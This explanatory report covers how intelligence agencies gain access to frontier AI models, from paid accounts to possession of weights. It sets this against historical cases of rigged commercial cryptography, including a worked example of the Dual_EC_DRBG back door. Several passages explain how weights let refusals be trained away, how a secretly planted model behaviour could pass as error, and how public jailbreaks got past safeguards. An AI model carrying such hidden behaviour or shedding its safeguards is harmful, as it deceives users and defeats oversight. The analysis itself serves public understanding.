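# Intelligence agencies' access to frontier AI models

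## What access to an AI model consists of

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in the United States. Intelligence agencies are customers for these models, which they want for analysing reports, working in foreign languages and finding weaknesses in computer networks. According to *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, by Vinh Nguyen and Horowitz, the government buys heavily from the AI companies but did not design the technology and could not replicate it. Nguyen was the first chief responsible AI officer of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency for electronic surveillance.

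In August 2026 the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said at an event in Maryland that his agency wanted "access to all the models". He did not name the companies or say whether any of them had given the NSA an unreleased system, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). "Access" could mean several things. A company could open an account for the agency, as it would for any business, put a copy of its model on the agency's secret network, or lend the agency an unreleased version for testing. It could also hand over the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which would let the agency run the model without the company. An account lets the agency ask the model questions, but with the weights it could also train the model to stop refusing requests, without the company's knowledge.

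### The agencies and the testing bodies

The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects government systems. It is part of the Defense Department, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War. General Joshua Rudd leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's command for operations in computer networks, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*. A model that finds software flaws is useful for both of the NSA's missions, because the agency can repair flaws in government systems and use flaws in foreign systems to break in. Anthropic withheld one such model, Mythos, from general release in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Defense One relays a New York Times report in which current and former officials said that the NSA was using Mythos experimentally to test the defences of American military networks and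 to see how well it finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones.

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) is separate from the Defense Department. It collects intelligence abroad, largely from human sources, analyses it, and carries out covert operations on the president's orders. The Director of National Intelligence coordinates the American intelligence agencies and their budgets but does not run their daily operations.

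CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre for AI, has no spying mission. It is part of a civilian standards body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Britain's nearest equivalent, the AI Security Institute (AISI), is also a civilian government body. GCHQ is the British counterpart of the NSA, and both agencies intercept communications and defend networks. Despite AISI's civilian status, the NSA's British counterparts have said that they access Mythos through it, according to Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

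### How a company makes and serves a model

A language model starts as a very large set of numbers with arbitrary values. In training, a computer processes enormous quantities of text with the model and repeatedly adjusts the numbers so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. The resulting numbers, called weights, are stored as a huge file, and anyone with the file and enough suitable chips can run the model.

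At this point the model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training then changes the weights further, using examples of good answers and scores for the model's own attempts, to set how the model behaves and what it refuses. Fine-tuning similarly changes the weights of a finished model by training it on new data, such as legal files or intercepted messages.

When the company serves the model to customers, it can steer the model's behaviour without changing its weights. The company or the customer writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. The company can also run classifiers, smaller programs that scan requests and answers and block some of them, and monitor accounts for signs of misuse.

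A refusal can come from a classifier that blocks the request or from the model's post-training. The company can switch off the classifier for one customer in an afternoon without changing the model. A changed system prompt may soften a refusal that comes from post-training, but removing it reliably takes more training and produces a different set of weights. The phrase "reduced safeguards" in a contract may mean that the classifier is off or that the model itself refuses less.

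The last part of access is hosting, meaning whose machines run the model. Whoever runs the machines can in principle log what passes through them and turn the service off. The available hardware also limits which models can run. In May 2026 the intelligence agencies did not have enough of Nvidia's newest Grace Blackwell chips to run current models from OpenAI and others on classified networks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, which summarises the New York Times. Mythos could also run on older chips, which reportedly made it the NSA's only quick solution.

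### The ladder of access

Access comes in at least seven forms, which differ in what the agency sees, what it can change, and what the company can still see or stop.

| Form of access | What the agency can see | What the agency can change | What the company can still see or stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paid use | Answers to its own requests | Its prompts and the tools it connects | Can log and filter requests, replace the model, close the account |
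| Use with reduced safeguards | Also answers that ordinary customers would not get | The same; the company does the loosening | Whatever monitoring the contract leaves in place |
| A copy on a classified network | Answers, and records of its own staff's use | Documents, tools and permissions around the copy | Anything from almost nothing to live filtering, depending on the contract |
| Testing before release | Behaviour of a model that the public does not yet have | Nothing directly; the company may act on the findings | Chooses the version, the duration and the depth of the tests |
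| A view of training data and research | How the company made the model, and its internal test results | Nothing directly | Chooses what to show, but cannot take the knowledge back |
| Possession of the weights | The model's inner workings | Everything about its own copy, refusals included | Nothing by technical means; only contract and law remain |
| A say in training | Whatever the company chooses to share | The behaviour of the model that everyone uses | Does the training itself, so it can decline, if it knows |

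AI auditors have names for some of these levels of access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes black-box access, where an outsider can only put questions to the model and read its answers, from white-box access to the weights and the calculations inside the model, and from outside-the-box access to the code, data, documents and internal evaluations. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) measures the strength of access by how close its holder comes to being able to rebuild the system from scratch, leaving resources aside. This measure works tolerably for most levels but not for influence over training, because an adviser who never sees the weights may still change the answers millions of people get from the model.

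**Ordinary paid use** can come later and with more limits for an agency than for the public. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reached federal customers in August 2026, a month after the public, through a service with the government's standard security approval for cloud products. How useful such a service is depends heavily on what the agency may connect to it. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports an anonymous official's complaint that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, had no interface through which other programs could call the models, no way to build agents and no link to the inbox. The official said they could do in 20 minutes with a private Claude subscription what took four hours on government systems.

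**Reduced safeguards** are better documented for unclassified systems than for classified ones. Scientific American reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to loosen safeguards for the Pentagon's unclassified systems. Anthropic built a separate family of models, Claude Gov, for classified users and says they "refuse less" when handling classified information. It says the models went through the same safety testing as its others, but does not say how it made them refuse less.

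The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) is based on a contract document that the government released in a lawsuit. The document lists "OpenAI Mission Models" among the things OpenAI was to deliver, and defines them as models for national security with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this was the Pentagon's draft and that it rejected the phrase. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. The Pentagon's request for such models is well supported, since OpenAI itself attributes the wording to the Pentagon, but it is not established that OpenAI agreed.

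**A copy on a classified network** is the form of access that companies describe most differently. By public accounts, Anthropic's Claude was the first large language model on such a network, through a platform made by the software company Palantir in late 2024. When the Defense Department later accused Anthropic of being a risk to military operations, the company answered in court that it had no visibility into the deployed model and no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (2026). An Anthropic executive, Thiyagu Ramasamy, had earlier said that the company could not stop Claude or change how it worked once the military was running it. *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026) reports that updates needed approval from the government and its cloud provider.

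OpenAI describes nearly the opposite in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It says that it deploys only through the cloud, runs and updates its own classifiers, keeps engineers with security clearance "in the loop", and can terminate the contract if the government breaks it. The agreement doesn't cover the NSA, which would need a new one. Anthropic gave its account to defend itself against a charge of possible sabotage, and OpenAI gave its account to answer critics who thought it had let the military use its models however it liked. The two accounts can still both be true, because "a copy on a classified network" specifies very little beyond where the model runs.

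The difference matters for any limit written into a contract. U.S. officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a classified contract then being developed between Anthropic and the NSA would bar use of the model on Americans' data. If Anthropic can see as little of the NSA's copy as it told the court it could see of the Pentagon's, it could not check whether the NSA complies. It would have to rely on the agency's own lawyers and overseers, and on any refusals it had trained into the model.

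Officials also announce access before it is fully in place. In May 2026 the Pentagon said that eight companies would deploy on its classified networks, but DefenseScoop (2026) could not find out which of them already had full authorisation. Access can also end for reasons unrelated to the agency or its contract. Parts of the NSA lost a later version, Mythos 5, for a time after the White House imposed limits on it (DiMolfetta, 2026).

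**Testing before release** lets an agency study a forthcoming model for up to 30 days under a voluntary scheme that the president ordered in June 2026. Testers who can only query the model can record what it does. Those who have the weights can also mount stronger attacks on it and fine-tune it to see what abilities its refusals conceal, as Bucknall, Chan and colleagues point out. By testing a model's hacking ability, an agency with the NSA's two missions can also learn early which networks have become easier to break into, including its own.

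**A view of training data and research** helps an agency decide where to look for weaknesses. The same knowledge would help anyone who wanted to tamper with the next model, so this form of access is more sensitive than the table's "nothing directly" might suggest.

**Possession of the weights** is different from hosting the model. In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that its Venado supercomputer, on a classified network, was running OpenAI's o3 model for national security research. This requires the weights to be on a government machine, but the laboratory's staff may still be barred from copying or retraining them, since a company can encrypt the file and control the key, or forbid changes by contract. Makers of open-weight models publish the weights, so any agency can download, copy and retrain them without asking. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep control of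 their leading models.

**A say in training** exists in a mild and public form. OpenAI says that researchers at the American national laboratories test its models and give structured feedback, which helps "shape how these tools evolve". Large customers of any software company do much the same. The worrying case is an agency getting a company, or one person inside it, to train in a disposition that other users do not know about. Researchers have studied that possibility by planting hidden behaviour in models. This differs from giving feedback, though both belong to the same level of access.

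### Shaping a model and extending a model

An agency might use its access to shape a model or to extend one, and public discussion tends to conflate the two. Shaping a model means influencing how it behaves for other users, openly or in secret. Extending a model means adding abilities, data, tools or permissions to a copy that the agency uses itself. An agency can extend a model a little with an ordinary account, further with a classified copy, and without technical limit if it holds the weights. Shaping the model the public uses requires some influence over what the company trains or serves. Testing a model or seeing the company's research doesn't change the model, but it can help an agency prepare to do either.

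A model can be trained further on secret data without changing the public's version, as a Pentagon plan shows. Until 2026 the language models on classified networks could read secret documents but did not learn from them. The Pentagon then discussed letting companies such as OpenAI and xAI train military versions on classified data, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which summarises an MIT Technology Review report based on an unnamed defence official. A copy of the model would go to an accredited data centre. Engineers would first try the training on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images, then on material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. The training would change the weights of that copy, while the public's version would keep running from the original file. The training could affect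 the public's version only if someone took the new weights or the data out of the secure centre. The department would own the data, and company staff would see it only rarely and with clearance.

Retrieval is a lighter way to extend a model, and it leaves even the copy's weights unchanged. A search program finds the relevant files and gives them to the model along with the question. According to The News International's *Can AI protect classified data?*, suppliers of these systems say they can restrict each analyst to the files that his or her job allows. Fine-tuning gives up some of that control. Once the content of a secret report is in the weights, there is no separate file to lock, and an analyst without clearance for the report might get parts of it by asking the model.

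The distinction is clear when an agency modifies its own copy of a model, but less clear when the company makes the changes. Anthropic built Claude Gov using feedback from its government customers and restricted it to users in classified environments, which makes it an extension in the sense used here. But Anthropic also trains the public Claude. If it reused a method or a batch of training data from Claude Gov in the next public version, a change made at an agency's request would reach ordinary users, and the agency would have shaped their model, perhaps unintentionally.

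## Intelligence agencies and commercial technology before AI, 1950s to 2013

The fear that an agency might secretly alter a commercial AI model rests mainly on what agencies did to earlier products. American and German intelligence owned a company that sold rigged cipher machines around the world. The NSA contributed a random-number generator to a public standard, and whoever chose its constants could have learned the secret keys of anyone who used it. The US government openly asked for a way to decrypt phone calls, and it compelled internet companies to hand over their users' messages. Four facts about each case are relevant to AI: whether the company was willing, compelled or unaware; who could have noticed; what made it public; and what happened afterwards.

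### Crypto AG

For decades, many governments encrypted their diplomatic and military messages with machines from Crypto AG, a firm near Zug in Switzerland. Its founder, Boris Hagelin, had made a fortune in the Second World War from a portable cipher machine for the US Army. In the early 1950s he designed a much better one, and American codebreakers feared that countries whose messages they could read would buy it. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) dates Hagelin's first secret deal with the United States to a dinner in Washington in 1951. He agreed to sell his best machines only to countries that the United States approved, and to sell older, weaker models to the others.

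Miller worked from an internal CIA history, finished in 2004, and from a parallel German account, so the story comes largely from the people who ran the operation. The GPDel, a Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, later obtained the CIA history and had no doubt that it was authentic. But the committee found mistakes in the history's account of Swiss affairs, according to the committee's report, *Fall Crypto AG* (2020).

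For about the first decade, the Americans only restricted which customers could buy which machines. The CIA put the arrangement in a written licence in 1960 and paid Hagelin for lost sales. According to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, the CIA and the NSA agreed in 1963 to rewrite the instruction manuals to give different customers different ideas of how to use the machines securely. The museum is a Dutch online collection whose founders advised the journalists on technical matters.

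In the mid-1960s the NSA began to design the internal workings of the cipher machines. An electronic cipher machine uses a secret key to generate a long stream of ones and zeros, which it adds to the message. The receiver uses the same key to generate the same stream and remove it. If the stream repeats, an eavesdropper can add together two intercepted stretches that used the same part of it. This cancels the stream and leaves a mixture of two plain messages, which codebreakers can separate.

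The machines made this stream with shift registers, rows of cells that each hold one bit. At every step the bits move along by one cell, the last bit joins the stream, and the circuit fills the empty cell with the sum of the bits in certain chosen cells. The choice of cells determines how long the stream runs before it repeats. A 16-cell register can run for at most 65,535 steps, and a poor choice of cells gives far fewer. Peter Jenks, an NSA analyst, saw that a clever mathematician could design a circuit whose output looked random and endless but repeated soon enough for the NSA's computers to break it. The NSA designed the cipher for Crypto's first electronic machine, the H-460, on this principle. Miller gives 1967 as its release date, but Crypto Museum says it was not ready until 1970 and that the Italian Army sent back the first 82 because they worked so badly.

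In June 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, bought Crypto AG in equal shares. Miller puts the price at about $5.75 million and Crypto Museum at about $7 million. A Liechtenstein law firm hid the owners behind shell companies and bearer shares, which carry no owner's name. Only one member of the new board knew of the CIA's involvement. The chief executives also knew, but most of the engineers and salesmen did not.

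Crypto AG sold to more than 120 countries. It always made at least two versions of its products, secure ones for friendly governments and rigged ones for the rest. At times in the 1980s, roughly 40 per cent of the foreign government messages the NSA decoded had been encrypted on its machines. The Soviet Union and China suspected that the company had ties to the West and never bought from it.

Crypto's own engineers repeatedly noticed the weaknesses in its machines. One of them, Peter Frutiger, apparently fixed Syria's machines on trips to Damascus. The NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian traffic, and the chief executive fired him in 1977. A year later the company hired Mengia Caflisch, an electrical engineer whom NSA officials thought "too bright to remain unwitting". She and a colleague, Juerg Spoerndli, became convinced that they could break one model by comparing only 100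 characters of encrypted text with the original. Caflisch later designed a cipher so strong that the NSA feared it would be unreadable. The factory had built it into 50 machines before executives found out, and the executives sold those machines to banks to keep them away from foreign governments.

The agencies wanted someone inside the company whom its engineers would respect, so in 1979 they recruited Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor, as a scientific adviser. Every six weeks he met NSA and German cryptologists, agreed on changes with them and took the designs back to the company. According to the German history, the rigged ciphers had to be "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and, if discovered, "easily masked as implementation or human errors". When Argentina suspected in 1982 that its machines had helped Britain in the Falklands War, Widman flew to Buenos Aires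 and blamed an old speech scrambler, and Argentina kept buying from the company.

The secret took half a century to come out in full. Iran arrested a Crypto salesman, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for nine months. He didn't know who owned the company, but he came home suspicious and began talking to Swiss journalists. The Baltimore Sun described parts of the NSA's role in 1995. At least half a dozen countries cancelled or suspended their contracts, though Iran resumed buying almost immediately. The BND had meanwhile sold its share to the CIA for $17 million, and the CIA kept the company until it sold the assets in 2018. Miller and journalists from the German and Swiss broadcasters ZDF and SRF published the full story in February 2020.

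The Swiss inquiry that followed found that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had also used the weakness. The service had known since autumn 1993 that foreign services owned the firm, and it later obtained, with the Americans' consent, the technical knowledge it needed to break the machines' encryption itself. It told no defence minister until 2019. Federal police investigated the company in 1994 and 1995 but had to stop without establishing who owned it. GPDel judged the cooperation with the Americans lawful but held the Swiss authorities partly responsible for what the company did. Shortly before the journalists published, the economics ministry suspended the general export licences of Crypto's successor firms, apparently to avoid bad publicity. GPDel considered the suspension legally unjustified.

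The committee was confident that Crypto AG never sold weak machines to the Swiss government, partly because Swiss officials could inspect and even influence a domestic maker's designs. But another Swiss manufacturer sold insecure equipment to federal agencies. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020) adds that SRF later identified the firm as Omnisec, and that its customers included the Swiss intelligence services and the bank UBS. Buying from a domestic supplier was evidently not enough of a safeguard unless somebody also examined the machines.

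### The Clipper chip

In 1993 the US government publicly proposed that American makers of telephones and other devices use a chip called Clipper, which would encrypt conversations strongly but still let the police listen in with a court order. The New York Times (1994) reported that the NSA designed the chip with NIST, the civilian standards institute.

The method is called key escrow. Two Clipper phones first agreed on a session key, an 80-bit secret number that encrypted that one call. At the start of the call, the chip also sent a "Law Enforcement Access Field", which contained a copy of the session key encrypted with a key known to the government. An investigator who recorded the call could use the government's key to recover the session key and decrypt the conversation, however strong the cipher was. Blaze's *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* describes this as the one feature that distinguished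 such systems from ordinary encryption. The secret cipher and tamper-resistant chip were meant to stop people from using the encryption without the access field.

In *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed how users could communicate under the government's strong cipher without giving it access to their messages. According to an article archived by EFF, a digital-rights group, he worked as an unpaid volunteer with a prototype of Tessera, a plug-in card that used the same escrow scheme. A receiving chip could not open the access field, so it tested only whether a 16-bit checksum in the field was correct. On average, one in 65,536 random fields passes such a test. A user could therefore have a computer try random fields until it found one that passed but was useless to the government.

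NIST replied that government researchers had known about the flaw and accepted it because few users would take the trouble to exploit it. An AT&T spokesman argued that Clipper phone users, unlike Tessera card users, could not get at the field. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist the government had chosen to help evaluate the chip, told The New York Times that the flaw did not undermine the chip. They had a point, since most wiretap targets would not have bothered to exploit the flaw.

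Clipper failed within a few years anyway, mainly because hardly anyone wanted it. The scheme was voluntary for private companies and their customers, and key escrow served the government rather than the buyer. Foreign customers had even less reason to choose a phone to which the US government held a key, and people could get encryption software without escrow. Because the government's access was public knowledge, people could debate it and refuse it, which Crypto AG's customers never had the chance to do.

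### Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption software needs random numbers, especially for its secret keys. An eavesdropper who can predict those numbers can work out the keys without breaking the cipher. Computers are poor at producing randomness, so they take a short random seed and stretch it into a longer sequence with a formula called a random-number generator. The NSA supplied one such generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, which NIST published as a standard in June 2006.

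The generator uses an elliptic curve, which here means the set of points (x, y) that satisfy a certain equation in arithmetic modulo a large prime number. A rule for adding two points gives a third, so one can multiply a point P by a whole number n by adding n copies of P together. If the numbers are large, a computer can easily calculate the result, nP, from n and P, but no known method recovers n from P and nP in a reasonable time.

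The standard fixes two points on the curve, P and Q. The generator keeps a secret number s, its internal state. Each round has three steps:

1. It calculates sP and keeps the x-coordinate. Call this r.
2. It calculates rQ, takes the x-coordinate, removes the top 16 bits and gives out the rest as random output.
3. It calculates rP, and the x-coordinate becomes the new state s.

The curve has a prime number of points, so there is some number d for which P = dQ. Normally nobody knows d. But whoever chooses the points can pick d first, calculate one point from the other, and publish two points that look like any others.

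Suppose an attacker knows d and for the moment ignore the missing 16 bits. The output gives the x-coordinate of rQ. From this the attacker can use the equation of the curve to find the point rQ itself, except for the sign of y, which turns out not to matter. The attacker then multiplies that point by d:

d(rQ) = r(dQ) = rP

The x-coordinate of rP is the generator's next state. The attacker never learns r and does not need it, because the next state determines every later output.

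For example, on the toy curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2 modulo 17, let Q = (5, 1) and the secret d = 4, so that P = 4Q = (3, 1). If the state is 2, then 2P = (13, 7) and r = 13. Then 13Q = (16, 4), so the output is 16, and 13P = (9, 1), so the new state is 9. The attacker sees only the 16. The points on the curve with x = 16 are (16, 4) and (16, 13), and multiplying them by d gives (9, 1) and (9, 16). Both have the x-coordinate 9, which is the new state.

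The missing bits add little work for the attacker. On the common curve with 256-bit numbers, the generator outputs 240 bits, or 30 bytes, in each round. The attacker has to try all 2¹⁶ = 65,536 values of the 16 missing bits, but only about half of these, roughly 32,768, give the x-coordinate of a point on the curve. For each remaining candidate, the attacker calculates a possible next state and its output, then compares that output with the generator's actual next output. Two more bytes are enough to eliminate nearly all the wrong candidates, which is why Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, a website by cryptographers, puts the requirement at 32 bytes. An ordinary computer can run this search quickly, and the attacker can often get the bytes because internet protocols send some of their random numbers unencrypted.

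Patent filings by Certicom, a Canadian cryptography company, show that both it and the NSA knew of the back door by 2005, according to Project Bullrun. Researchers in the Netherlands separately found in early 2006 that the generator's output was slightly uneven. Niederhagen's *Dual EC* recounts that NIST still published the standard a few months later, and that it became part of the usual government certification for random-number generators.

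In August 2007 two Microsoft employees, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, presented the attack in a few slides at a cryptography conference. In *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90* they pointed out that the standard gave Q without explaining where it came from. They could prove that d existed, but not that anyone had it. Schneier (2007) publicized the problem more widely that November in *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG* and advised people not to use the generator under any circumstances. He also saw no engineering reason for it, since by his account it ran about a thousand times slower than the standard's alternatives.

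It stayed in use in part because RSA, a large American security company, had made it the default in its BSAFE software toolkit in 2004. Other companies built products with BSAFE, and their customers would not have known which generator was running. In December 2013 Reuters reported, from two unnamed people familiar with the contract, that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to set this default. RSA denied that it had knowingly used a flawed generator for money. If both accounts are accurate, RSA willingly accepted the NSA's design without knowing what it did. But ignorance could explain RSA's choice only until 2007, because the company kept the default for six years after Shumow and Ferguson's talk that year.

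Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, greatly strengthened the suspicion, although no one outside the NSA has ever produced d. In September 2013 The New York Times, The Guardian and ProPublica used the documents to report that the NSA had worked to weaken commercial encryption and influence standards, and the Times linked this to the flaw found in 2007. NIST recommended the same month that people stop using the generator, according to Route Fifty's *Suspect NIST crypto standard long thought to have a back door* (2013), and RSA gave its customers the same advice. NIST later removed the generator from the standard.

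### PRISM

Snowden's documents also revealed PRISM, under which the NSA collected messages from Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Apple and nearly every other major American technology company, in the words of PBS. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, lets the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence authorise surveillance of foreigners abroad and compel communications companies to help, so the NSA did not need to change the companies' products. The NSA may not target Americans under Section 702, but it also collects their messages when they write to a target.

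The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent federal body, published a report on the programme in July 2014. In PRISM, the government sends a company a "selector", such as an email address, and the company must hand over the communications to and from it. A court approves the general procedures and categories once a year, but not each target.

The companies were therefore compelled, and at least one, Yahoo, had resisted. It challenged an order under the temporary law that preceded Section 702, lost in a secret court in 2008, and could not tell its users about the case until years later. Secrecy rules also prevented the companies from disclosing orders under Section 702. When the press published the PRISM slides in June 2013, Google, Apple, Facebook and others denied giving the NSA "direct access" to their servers, and several said they had never heard of PRISM.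 One slide, however, described collection directly from the servers. Both denials can be defended, because PRISM was an internal NSA name that the companies had no reason to know, and handing over one account's messages on demand is different from opening the servers. But a user who read only the denials would have underestimated how much the government could obtain.

Very few outsiders could have exposed this, because a user's email works the same whether or not the company sends a copy to the NSA. The companies' legal staff, the agencies, the court and the intelligence committees of Congress knew, but none of them was free to disclose it.

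The same companies also had data collected without their knowledge. The Washington Post reported in October 2013, again from Snowden's documents, that the NSA and its British counterpart had tapped the private cables linking Google's and Yahoo's data centres abroad. The companies responded by encrypting those links. They could do much less about PRISM, though in early 2014 the government allowed them to publish the number of orders in broad ranges. According to a summary by the law firm Hunton, the oversight board's report concluded that the programme had operated within the law. Congress has since renewed Section 702.

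### What carries over to AI models

An agency that wants to read what people tell a chatbot has little reason to tamper with the model. Crypto AG's customers encrypted their messages before sending them, so the CIA had to weaken the machines. Users of a hosted AI model send their questions to the company in readable form, and an order like those behind PRISM could obtain them if the law covers the company. Altering the model would instead let an agency influence what the model tells certain users or does for them. For example, the model might leave a security hole in software it writes for them.

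Such an alteration would probably be harder to find than the one in Dual_EC_DRBG. Shumow and Ferguson needed only a published standard with two points and a few equations, and any mathematician could check their argument. A large model has many billions of weights, set by training rather than chosen one by one by engineers. If the company publishes the weights, outsiders can run more tests, but they still cannot work out from them what the model will do in every situation. It is also hard to say what a model's correct answer would have been. Crypto's engineers knew exactly what a good cipher should do, so Caflisch could tell that something was wrong. Models often give odd or biased answers for innocent reasons, so a deliberate flaw would easily meet the requirement, described in the German history, that it pass for human error.

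On the other hand, an agency would have less control over an altered model than the NSA had over these products. Only someone with d can exploit Dual_EC's structure, and they succeed practically every time. Training is much less exact, so a planted behaviour might show up when it should not, or fail when the agency needed it. The company also retrains its models frequently, and its staff could remove the behaviour without knowing it was there.

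A hosted AI model is harder for customers to inspect than the machines Crypto AG sold. Crypto's customers owned their machines and could take them apart, though few had the skill, and the old machines remain in museums as evidence. A company that hosts a model can give different customers different versions, as Crypto did with its two product lines, and replace them the next day, leaving customers with only the answers. An agency that holds its own copy of the weights is better protected against such substitutions than the public is.

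Official checks have a poor record. NIST put the NSA's generator into a federal standard despite warnings, and CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, is part of NIST. In Switzerland, the GPDel received repeated updates on the police investigation of Crypto AG in 1994 and looked specifically into cryptology in 2007 and 2009. The intelligence service had known who owned the company since 1993 but did not tell the committee on any of those occasions.

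## Testing agreements and classified versions of models, 2018 to 2025

The Defense Department started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. It wanted software that would pick out vehicles, buildings and people in the footage. Google supplied image-recognition software and said the software only flagged images for people to review. Google's employees found out about the work within months, unlike most of Crypto AG's employees, who never learned that intelligence agencies owned their company. The Google employees who objected answered that once the military had the technology, it could easily use it to help launch weapons. They put a stop to Google's work on the project.

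In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the chief executive to cancel Project Maven, and about a dozen later resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, but allowed other military work, such as cybersecurity. The project continued without Google, and Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and spy agencies, built a later version called the Maven Smart System.

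Other AI companies had their own bans, which they could change without anyone's consent, and they began loosening them in 2024. OpenAI's usage policy ruled out "military and warfare" until that January, when the company deleted the phrase but kept a ban on developing or using weapons. It said it wanted to allow national security work such as cyber defence. In June 2024 Anthropic made exceptions to its policy so that selected agencies could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, but still not for designing weapons or malicious hacking. Meta opened its Llama models to defence contractors that November. *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI*, a news report from the same month, attributes the companies' interest in defence customers to "strategic and fiscal reasons". Google dropped its promises on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, and two of its executives argued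 that democracies should lead in AI with companies' help.

### Reports and tests for a civilian institute

The government also wanted to know what the companies were building. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950 that gives the president powers over industry. It obliged companies to report to the Commerce Department if they trained, or planned to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A common estimate of the calculations in training is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, the word fragments in the training text. A model with a trillion weights and 17 trillion tokens would just cross the line:

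6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁶

Such a company had to tell Commerce about its training plans, who held the weights, how it protected them from theft, and how the model had performed in red-team tests, in which people try to make it behave harmfully. The government would therefore know where the most powerful models were but would not receive them. The order did not require anyone to publish the reports. Commerce proposed a quarterly reporting rule in September 2024 but never finalised it. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

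Access to unreleased models came through voluntary agreements. On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would have access to each company's major new models before and after their release. It would also work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) notes that the memoranda were not legally binding. NIST's announcement does not specify whether "access" meant querying a model or examining its weights.

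The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include all the frontier companies. The American and British institutes nevertheless published joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and on OpenAI's o1 that December. In the first report, testers used publicly known jailbreaks to get past most of the safeguards they tried. The public learned of these results only because the institutes chose to publish them, and readers could not know what the reports left out.

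The institute was civilian, but it shared its work. In November 2024 it formed a task force on the national security risks of AI models, and the NSA was among the first members. A user who trusted the institute because it did no spying would also have had to consider who else received its findings.

### National Security Memorandum 25

Biden's order had also called for a memorandum on AI in national security, which he signed on 24 October 2024 and Trump rescinded in June 2026. An administration official told reporters that it directed the security agencies to gain access to the "most powerful AI systems", according to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily. *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), an entry in Georgetown University's AGORA database of AI policy, shows that the memorandum told the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department to consider large-scale AI whenever they planned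 new computing facilities and, where appropriate, to build ones that could run frontier models for intelligence analysis. A classified annex covered other matters, including how to counter adversaries' use of AI.

The memorandum divided testing among agencies by subject and by whether the tests were classified. The AI Safety Institute became the companies' main point of contact for voluntary testing, but it led only the unclassified tests. It had 180 days to seek to test at least two frontier models before their release for dangers that included helping with hacking and with chemical or biological weapons. The NSA's AI Security Center had 120 days to develop "rapid systematic classified testing" of how much models could help with cyberattacks if misused. The Energy Department was responsible for testing nuclear and radiological risks.

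The Energy Department's instructions went furthest. According to the text in the American Presidency Project, an archive of presidential documents, the department was to arrange the technical and legal means to move companies' proprietary models quickly and securely to its own testing facilities. It was then to test a frontier model as delivered and, as appropriate, after fine-tuning or other changes that could enhance its performance. If a company agreed, a government laboratory could therefore have received its model and retrained it, for the stated purpose of measuring the danger.

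Similarly, an NSA test that shows how useful a model would be to a criminal hacker also shows how useful it would be to the NSA. The memorandum evidently addressed this difficulty for chemical and biological tests, since it asked for safeguards so that nobody would misconstrue those tests as "offensive capability development". It included no such request for the NSA's cyber tests.

The memorandum did not require every agency to go through the civilian institute. The text published by the American Presidency Project let any agency test a model before its release to decide whether to buy it, and gave the institute no role in judging whether a model suited national security work. Agencies had to share their safety test results with the institute within 30 days, but only as far as classification rules allowed. The institute had to report to the president every year, but the memorandum did not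 require a public version of the report.

The White House issued a framework alongside the memorandum, with rules for how agencies could use AI. According to AGORA's copy, it forbade them to use AI to:

- profile, target or track people solely because they exercise legal rights such as free speech;
- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer;
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of their ethnicity, sex, religion or similar characteristics;
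- infer a person's emotions from data about him or her, without a lawful and justified reason;
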